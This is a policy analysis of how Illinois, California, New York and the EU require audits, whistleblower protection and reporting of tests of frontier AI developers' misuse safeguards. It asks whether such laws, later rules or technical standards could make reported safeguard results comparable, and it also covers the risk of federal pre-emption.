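The audit mainly tests whether the developer follows its framework. Suppose the developer promises in its framework that an outside firm will attack the biological classifier for 200 hours before each release. The auditor could check the contract, the firm's logs and the date of its report, and would probably discover if the firm had worked only 20 hours. But the act doesn't require the auditor to attack the classifier or decide whether 200 hours is enough.

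How much an audit reveals about safeguards depends on the framework it checks. The audit would reveal more about the safeguards' strength if the framework set a level of performance. For example, if the developer had promised not to release a model unless its classifier withstood attack for at least 40 hours, and the firm got its first full answer after 31 hours, the auditor should report a material deviation.

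Section 10 bans false statements, which gives auditors another reason to look at test results. An auditor who takes the ban seriously would have to compare the company's public claims with its records, and should notice if the company published a 98 percent block rate when its records showed 80 percent. The auditor could still accept an accurate figure from a very easy test.

Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will make the summaries easier to collect from many companies, but not easier to compare.

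#### Independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. It isn't clear that these rules would stop a developer from hiring the same firm it pays to attack its classifiers. The auditor would at least have to disclose any conflict of interest among its staff.

The company must give auditors all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. But it can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of pages of test logs with a system card.

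Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the state agency also receive a redacted copy, and if they request access to the report, the act grants it only "with redactions". This limit is strange because these officials have to enforce the law. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, so legislators must have expected them to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

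Opponents questioned whether anyone could do these audits properly. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, saw nothing in an early version that would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Later amendments clarified who was eligible, and the act now requires auditors to have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

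TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That concern is reasonable when a developer's framework commits it only to "robust" safeguards, but much less so when the framework commits it to 200 hours of testing. MultiState points out that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

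### California's optional audits and New York's bill

California's governor signed two laws on AI audits together in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. Neither makes a developer have its safeguards audited.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Applicants must explain which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so an approved organisation could in principle test a classifier. But the law doesn't require developers to hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

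Legislators moved the bill away from tests of the product. In an earlier version, a covered audit assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security under state law, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the enacted version, an audit covers the internal controls, processes and systems necessary for compliance. An auditor could therefore approve a company's procedure for testing classifiers without examining how well any classifier works.

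Developers also lost much of their incentive to volunteer for audits. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits for injury or damage, and a later version would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit to a recognised standard is only relevant evidence. This avoids legally protecting companies that get weak audits, but it also gives companies less reason to pay for thorough ones.

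Under AB 1405, the same agency must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 and let people report misconduct there. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened a rule meant to keep auditors independent. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer the month after the audit may be reluctant to criticise its classifiers.

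New York came closer to Illinois's approach with S10373, a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026. Large developers would have had to hire a verifier every year to assess whether they followed their framework, whether their redactions were proper, and whether their public statements conflicted with the verifier's findings. The verifier would also have had to identify where a framework needed more "clarity and detail" to make compliance easier to assess (New York State Senate, 2026).

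Under that last item, if a framework promised only "robust safeguards", the verifier could report that nobody could tell whether the company had kept its promise. Illinois requires auditors to recommend improvements only where they find material deviations, and they may find none if the framework is vague.

The bill would have gone to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. It hadn't become law by July 2026, when Cooley wrote that New York still didn't require independent audits.

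| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York S10373 (not law as of July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for large developers? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, every year |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with section 10, and internal controls | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with the framework, its clarity, redactions and public statements |
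| State approval of auditors | None, but the act sets qualifications | Registration from 2029; optional recognition as a verification organisation | Accreditation from 2029 |
| What officials can see | Redacted report | No general right to reports in SB 813 | Unredacted report on request |
| What the public can see | Summary and redacted report | No duty to publish audit reports in SB 813 | Summary, published by the verifier |

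### Employees who know that a claim is false

The developer's own employees are the people most likely to know that a published figure is wrong. An engineer who ran the tests would know if the outside firm had spent 20 hours instead of the reported 200, or if managers had left out the worst result.

Illinois forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of its frontier AI law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. A materially false statement about safeguards against catastrophic risk is a violation, so an employee who reports one wouldn't also have to prove that the model was dangerous. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. California's SB 53 contains similar protections.

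These rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer would probably qualify, but a tester at the outside firm is not the developer's employee. The rules protect reports to officials and managers, but not to journalists. In Illinois, the state's general Whistleblower Act may protect other employees.

New York's act has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

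The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, the directive is the firmer protection. An employee who told the AI Office about a missing test could also give it a reason to use its new powers, because the office would know which records to request.

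## Could later rules or technical standards make the reports comparable?

They could, in several ways that wouldn't require a new law. New York's oversight office can write regulations, both state laws require developers to explain how they use outside standards, and the EU code holds developers to a "state of the art" that changes as research advances. As of December 2026, none of these appears to have produced a shared format for safeguard results.

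### New York's power to add reporting rules

Section 1429 of the RAISE Act gives DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, general power to adopt regulations implementing the act. The section also lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency, according to the New York State Senate text.

Suppose DIGIT wanted every large developer to publish the same short table for each safeguard test, showing the hours spent, the testers' skills, what counted as a success and the number of successes. If a developer already had to summarise the test in its transparency report, DIGIT could treat the table as the format for that summary and rely on its general power. But many safeguard tests probably fall outside the required summaries, and for those DIGIT would need the clause on additional requirements.

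A developer might object that the clause's examples don't include test results. The examples are information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and the transmission of frameworks to the office. DIGIT could answer that the list is expressly open-ended and that the act's findings call for standardised disclosure. A weaker objection is that the office may only "consider" such requirements and can't adopt them. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the clause nearly pointless.

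The act's history is less helpful to DIGIT. New York's courts sometimes strike down regulations that settle a policy question the legislature left open. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on their own. A developer could point out that legislators removed the RAISE Act's duty to keep replicable test records. But a reporting table would require much less than that duty, and DIGIT has an express power over reporting, while the health agency relied on a very general mandate. A modest rule would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge.

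The clause may also cover more than the rest of the act, because it isn't expressly limited to catastrophic risk. DIGIT could try to use it to ask about safeguards against human-directed hacking, but developers would reply that any new requirement has to fit the act's "underlying purpose".

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the office's power to issue rules among the protections that go beyond California's. So far, though, the guidance that National Law Review describes covers procedure, such as when to register and file. Governor Hochul said in September that she would explore ways to build on the act, WRFA reports. One of her ideas is a "kill switch" for AI systems (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), which would add a new safeguard but wouldn't help anyone compare the existing ones.

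DIGIT could also encourage comparison without writing a rule. From January 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety and any changes it recommends to the act. It could include a table showing which developers publish test hours, success counts and results with the safeguards off. Some developers might then publish the missing figures to avoid embarrassment.

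The state's new research centre at Binghamton could go further and run the same test on every public model. Engadget reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, with computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. The results would be comparable even if the developers' own reports did not change, but only for models that the public can use.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have, so that officials in several states could read the same documents. In New York, however, the confidential documents are mainly incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, so officials would learn little from them about safeguards on public models.

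### The bill on minimum standards

In May 2026, Senator Gounardes introduced a stronger bill, S10456, which would have required DIGIT to regulate instead of leaving it optional. According to the New York State Senate text, the office would have had to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 requiring large developers' safety frameworks to meet minimum standards "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

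The bill doesn't name a metric for safeguards or a format for reporting them. DIGIT would have had to consider industry best practices, national and international standards, and laws in other jurisdictions, which would include the EU's. It would also have had to consult academics, civil society, the attorney general and developers, and then review the regulations every year.

The bill covers only frameworks, but it could have changed the transparency reports too. If the minimum standards had required every framework's risk assessment to include an expert attack on the safeguards, developers would have had to include at least a summary of the outcome in the report. Some developers can probably leave such results out under the current rules, and DIGIT could have prevented that with one sentence in a regulation.

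A minimum standard might not have made the reports comparable. Such a standard could require frameworks to describe "robust" safeguards, which would add almost nothing. Even a demanding standard for frameworks would leave developers free to summarise, unless DIGIT also used section 1429 to prescribe the summary's contents.

In early June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026). It doesn't appear to have moved since. New York's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026, so a senator would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027 and would probably move the 2028 deadline back.

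### California's yearly review

The California Department of Technology's yearly review of the state's law concerns only who the law covers. The department invited comments until 1 June 2026 on the three definitions listed for review on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a particular company. Outside verification would be just as useful for claims about safeguards, but the act doesn't require the department to consider it there. The review can affect safeguard reporting only indirectly. For example, if the department recommended a lower revenue threshold and the legislature agreed, more companies would have to publish a framework and risk summaries, each in its own format.

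The Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymised report on critical safety incidents every year. Unlike DIGIT, it has no general power to add items to developers' public reports. A common format in California would therefore need either a new statute or voluntary agreement among developers.

SB 813, which covers voluntary audits, is the closest thing to a follow-up law. The agency that recognises auditors under it could favour those that propose a common set of metrics, but developers wouldn't have to hire them. Spangler reports that Governor Newsom's recent proposals include a kill switch, which is a safeguard rather than a reporting requirement.

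### Outside standards in the state frameworks

Later standards could also make the reports comparable under both state laws. The first subject each law lists for safety frameworks is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The Public.Law text doesn't limit this to standards that existed when the law passed, so a standard that appears in 2028 would count without an amendment.

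An international body could publish a standard for reporting safeguard tests. It might define one attacker, a biology graduate with three months and a paid account, and ask developers to report how many hours such a person needs to get a first full answer. Each large developer would then have to consider, at its next yearly review, what to write about the standard in its framework.

If a developer wrote a voluntary technical standard into its framework, it would have to follow that standard, which would become enforceable against it. If the framework also made the standard's test part of the risk assessment, the developer's transparency report would have to summarise the result.

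A competitor could instead write, "We monitor emerging standards and incorporate them where appropriate." This might be enough in California, because the law requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" the subject. New York requires detail, so the competitor should have to say more there, perhaps which standards it uses and why it rejected the new one. But readers would still have no result to compare.

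The clause arguably requires more. A developer can't describe how it incorporates standards if it incorporates none, so the clause seems to assume that it uses at least some. But the laws don't say which ones. A company could follow a cybersecurity standard and a general management standard and claim to have met the requirement, even if neither standard covers safeguard tests.

The phrase "industry-consensus" is also weak because the companies least willing to report could help prevent a reporting practice from qualifying. If three large developers agreed on a format and two refused, it would be hard to say that the industry had reached consensus. National and international standards don't depend on that sort of agreement, though companies usually take part in writing them.

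The clause would probably work best once most developers had voluntarily adopted a standard. The remaining companies would then have to explain publicly why they hadn't, and customers or DIGIT could ask them about it.

### How the EU code's standard can rise

The EU code goes further than the state laws because it requires signatories to use good methods as well as describe them. Evaluations must be at least "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues don't tie that term or "best practice" to a fixed date, so the required standard can rise without a change to the text.

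For example, if a research group released a program that automatically finds new jailbreaks, and it defeated classifiers that had passed every scripted test, a signatory preparing its next model would have trouble arguing that scripted tests alone were still state of the art.

Models already on the market could be affected too. Measure 7.6 lists a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods among the grounds for updating a Model Report. If the program cast serious doubt on an earlier test of the safeguards, the developer would have to repeat the risk assessment and report the results. Several developers might then use the same program, which would give the AI Office figures for several models from one method.

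Under Measure 1.3, signatories must also update their safety framework as appropriate so that it remains at least state-of-the-art. The AI Office can ask why they chose a particular method, which makes it harder to keep an old test just because the results look good.

This mechanism has some limits:

- Several methods can be at the forefront at once. One company could use the new program and another could hire experts, and both would comply.
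- The code applies "state of the art" to evaluations, risk modelling and the framework, but doesn't expressly apply it to the layout of the Model Report. A better way to present results may not become compulsory even if everyone admires it.
- Best practice depends on what the providers themselves accept. A method that academics and government institutes recommend, but companies ignore, could be state of the art without ever becoming best practice.

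#### Guidance and information requests

The AI Office could make the reports comparable sooner by issuing guidance. In the recitals, signatories recognise that the safety chapter "is to be interpreted in conjunction and in accordance with" the office's guidance on the AI Act. The office could therefore publish a form for the Model Report and say that completing it is a good way to satisfy Measure 7.3. Guidance can't create duties that the Act and the code don't contain, so a signatory could still submit a report in its own format. Most would probably use the form to avoid guessing what the office wants.

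There doesn't appear to be such a form yet. The AI Office also doesn't seem to have issued a revised safety chapter in 2026, so the July 2025 text still applies.

The office may not need either one to collect comparable data. It could use its existing power to demand information and ask every provider how many hours testers spent attacking the safeguards, what access they had, and how often they succeeded. This is probably the quickest of the European routes. Its main drawback is that the answers would stay confidential. They also wouldn't be comparable if the companies had run different tests.

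#### Revising or replacing the code

The AI Act also directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice, particularly as standards emerge. A revised safety chapter could add what the present one lacks, such as a standard attacker for misuse. But signing the code is voluntary, and if a revision went much further than the Act seems to require, some companies might refuse it and show compliance in their own way, as Meta does now.

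A European harmonised standard would avoid part of that problem. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, providers can rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard is available, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following the standard would still be optional, but non-signatories such as Meta would have a strong reason to do so.

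Standards work under the Act has focused on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, which a different part of the law covers. A standard for safeguards on general-purpose models is likely to take years, because the people writing it need to agree on what to measure and the science is still changing. In the meantime, signatories can rely on international standards under the code's recitals, to the extent that these standards cover the code's provisions. The code's glossary also lists using "technical model evaluation standards" as one way to show that a test is reproducible.

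### Forms that regulators could adopt

Regulators could start from a template that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025 alongside its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. The template is a list of questions for developers, beginning with what protection they need and ending with their evidence that they have achieved it.

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it the same year after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. It comes with a three-page form.

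The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft guide to managing misuse risk, AI 800-1. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and companies can be certified against it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* describes how its members build and test safeguards.

| Document | What a developer would fill in or document | Does it cover safeguard strength? |
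|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute template | Protection required, attackers and assumptions; safeguards plan; evidence that the safeguards are sufficient; plans for testing after release; overall justification | Yes, in a unit the developer chooses |
| STREAM | Threat the test relates to; number of questions and scoring; model version and elicitation; scores with uncertainty; human baseline; interpretation | No, it covers capability |
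| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | How the developer anticipates, measures and manages misuse risk; no single form | Partly, as one topic among several |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI | No |
| *Frontier Mitigations* | No form; describes methods | It discusses how to test strength |

The institute's template fits misuse safeguards best. For the invented classifier, the developer would first state a requirement, for example that a novice with an ordinary account shouldn't be able to get full answers to the ten requests within 40 hours. It would then describe the classifier, report that the outside firm got its first full answer after 31 hours, and say when it would test again and whether the result was good enough. A reader would see that 31 hours fell short of the 40-hour requirement.

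The template wouldn't make the developer's report comparable with its competitors' reports, because each company writes its own requirement. Another developer could assume a less determined attacker, set its requirement at ten hours, and pass with a weaker classifier. If DIGIT or the AI Office adopted the template, it would have to specify the attacker and the unit of measurement.

STREAM is more precise about the details that let a reader judge a result, although it applies them to capability tests. It asks for the number of questions, the uncertainty of the scores and the test conditions, including which safeguards were switched on. Similar fields would help readers judge safeguard results. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the refusal rate for BioTIER requests but not the number of requests, which a form like STREAM's would include.

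The most useful form would probably combine the institute's questions with STREAM's fields. STREAM's own form could accompany it to show what the model can do without its safeguards. This would require no new science, but someone would have to choose a standard attacker for each type of risk, and companies would argue about the choice.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest of these documents for a developer to cite, because certification already exists, but it is the least informative about safeguards. A company could have good procedures for reviewing its classifiers and still use one that attackers can bypass within hours. If developers met the state laws' clause on international standards mainly by citing this certificate, readers would learn little about how well the safeguards work.

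### Federal pre-emption

All the American routes depend on the states keeping their power to regulate frontier models. Federal law overrides, or "pre-empts", state law where the two conflict or where Congress decides to take over a subject. Pozza and colleagues describe the RAISE Act as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with a single federal one.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. According to Spangler, it mentions pre-emption of state AI rules a dozen times and announces an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with the policy. The order can't repeal those laws, so the task force has to persuade a court. Neither California's law nor New York's had been overturned as of November 2026. Infobae described California's as in force, and National Law Review was advising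 developers to prepare for New York's.

The order also tells the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast services, to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. The commission's authority over AI models is doubtful because Congress gave it power over communications. The order doesn't specify what developers would have to report, so the standard could include or omit safeguard tests.

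#### Would a reporting table survive in court?

A state that required more detailed reports might face a free-speech challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. The court thought the law forced companies to express opinions on controversial matters. Courts are usually more tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products.

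This distinction may favour common measures. The hours testers spent and the number of successful attacks are facts, whereas an essay on why a company considers its remaining risk acceptable is closer to opinion. New York might therefore find it easier to defend requiring a short table than a broad explanation, though a developer could still argue that the choice of test is controversial.

The administration's other main complaint is inconsistency. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. A form that only New York used would support that complaint. If New York adopted a form that developers already completed for the AI Office, it would add much less work and weaken the complaint somewhat.

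#### What a federal law might keep

Congress could pre-empt the states far more securely than an executive order can. The effect on safeguard disclosure would depend on how it did so:

- A law that barred states from regulating frontier models and put nothing in their place would end the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Companies could carry on publishing system cards, but no state could penalise them for dropping the safeguard results.
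- A law modelled on SB 53 would keep the frameworks and the summaries of risk assessments. It would probably also keep the doubt about whether safeguard tests have to appear, and if it stopped states from adding anything, New York could no longer resolve that doubt through section 1429.
- A federal minimum that left states free to go further would preserve every state route described above.

In the summer of 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a federal bill that would require covered developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" an AI system, Spangler reports. On that description, a developer could comply without telling anyone how well its classifiers resist jailbreaks.

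The state laws already take some account of federal rules. New York's office may designate a federal incident-reporting law that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply by following the federal law. California's Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with federal ones as far as this fits the act's purposes. Neither law has a similar provision for safeguard reports, so a federal reporting standard could leave developers with two sets of documents to produce unless Congress or a court removed one of the requirements.

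Federal pre-emption of the state laws wouldn't affect the EU code, so American signatories would still have to send the AI Office their Model Reports. Without the state laws, the AI Office might learn as much as before about a San Francisco company's classifiers, but Californians would have to rely on whatever the company chose to publish.
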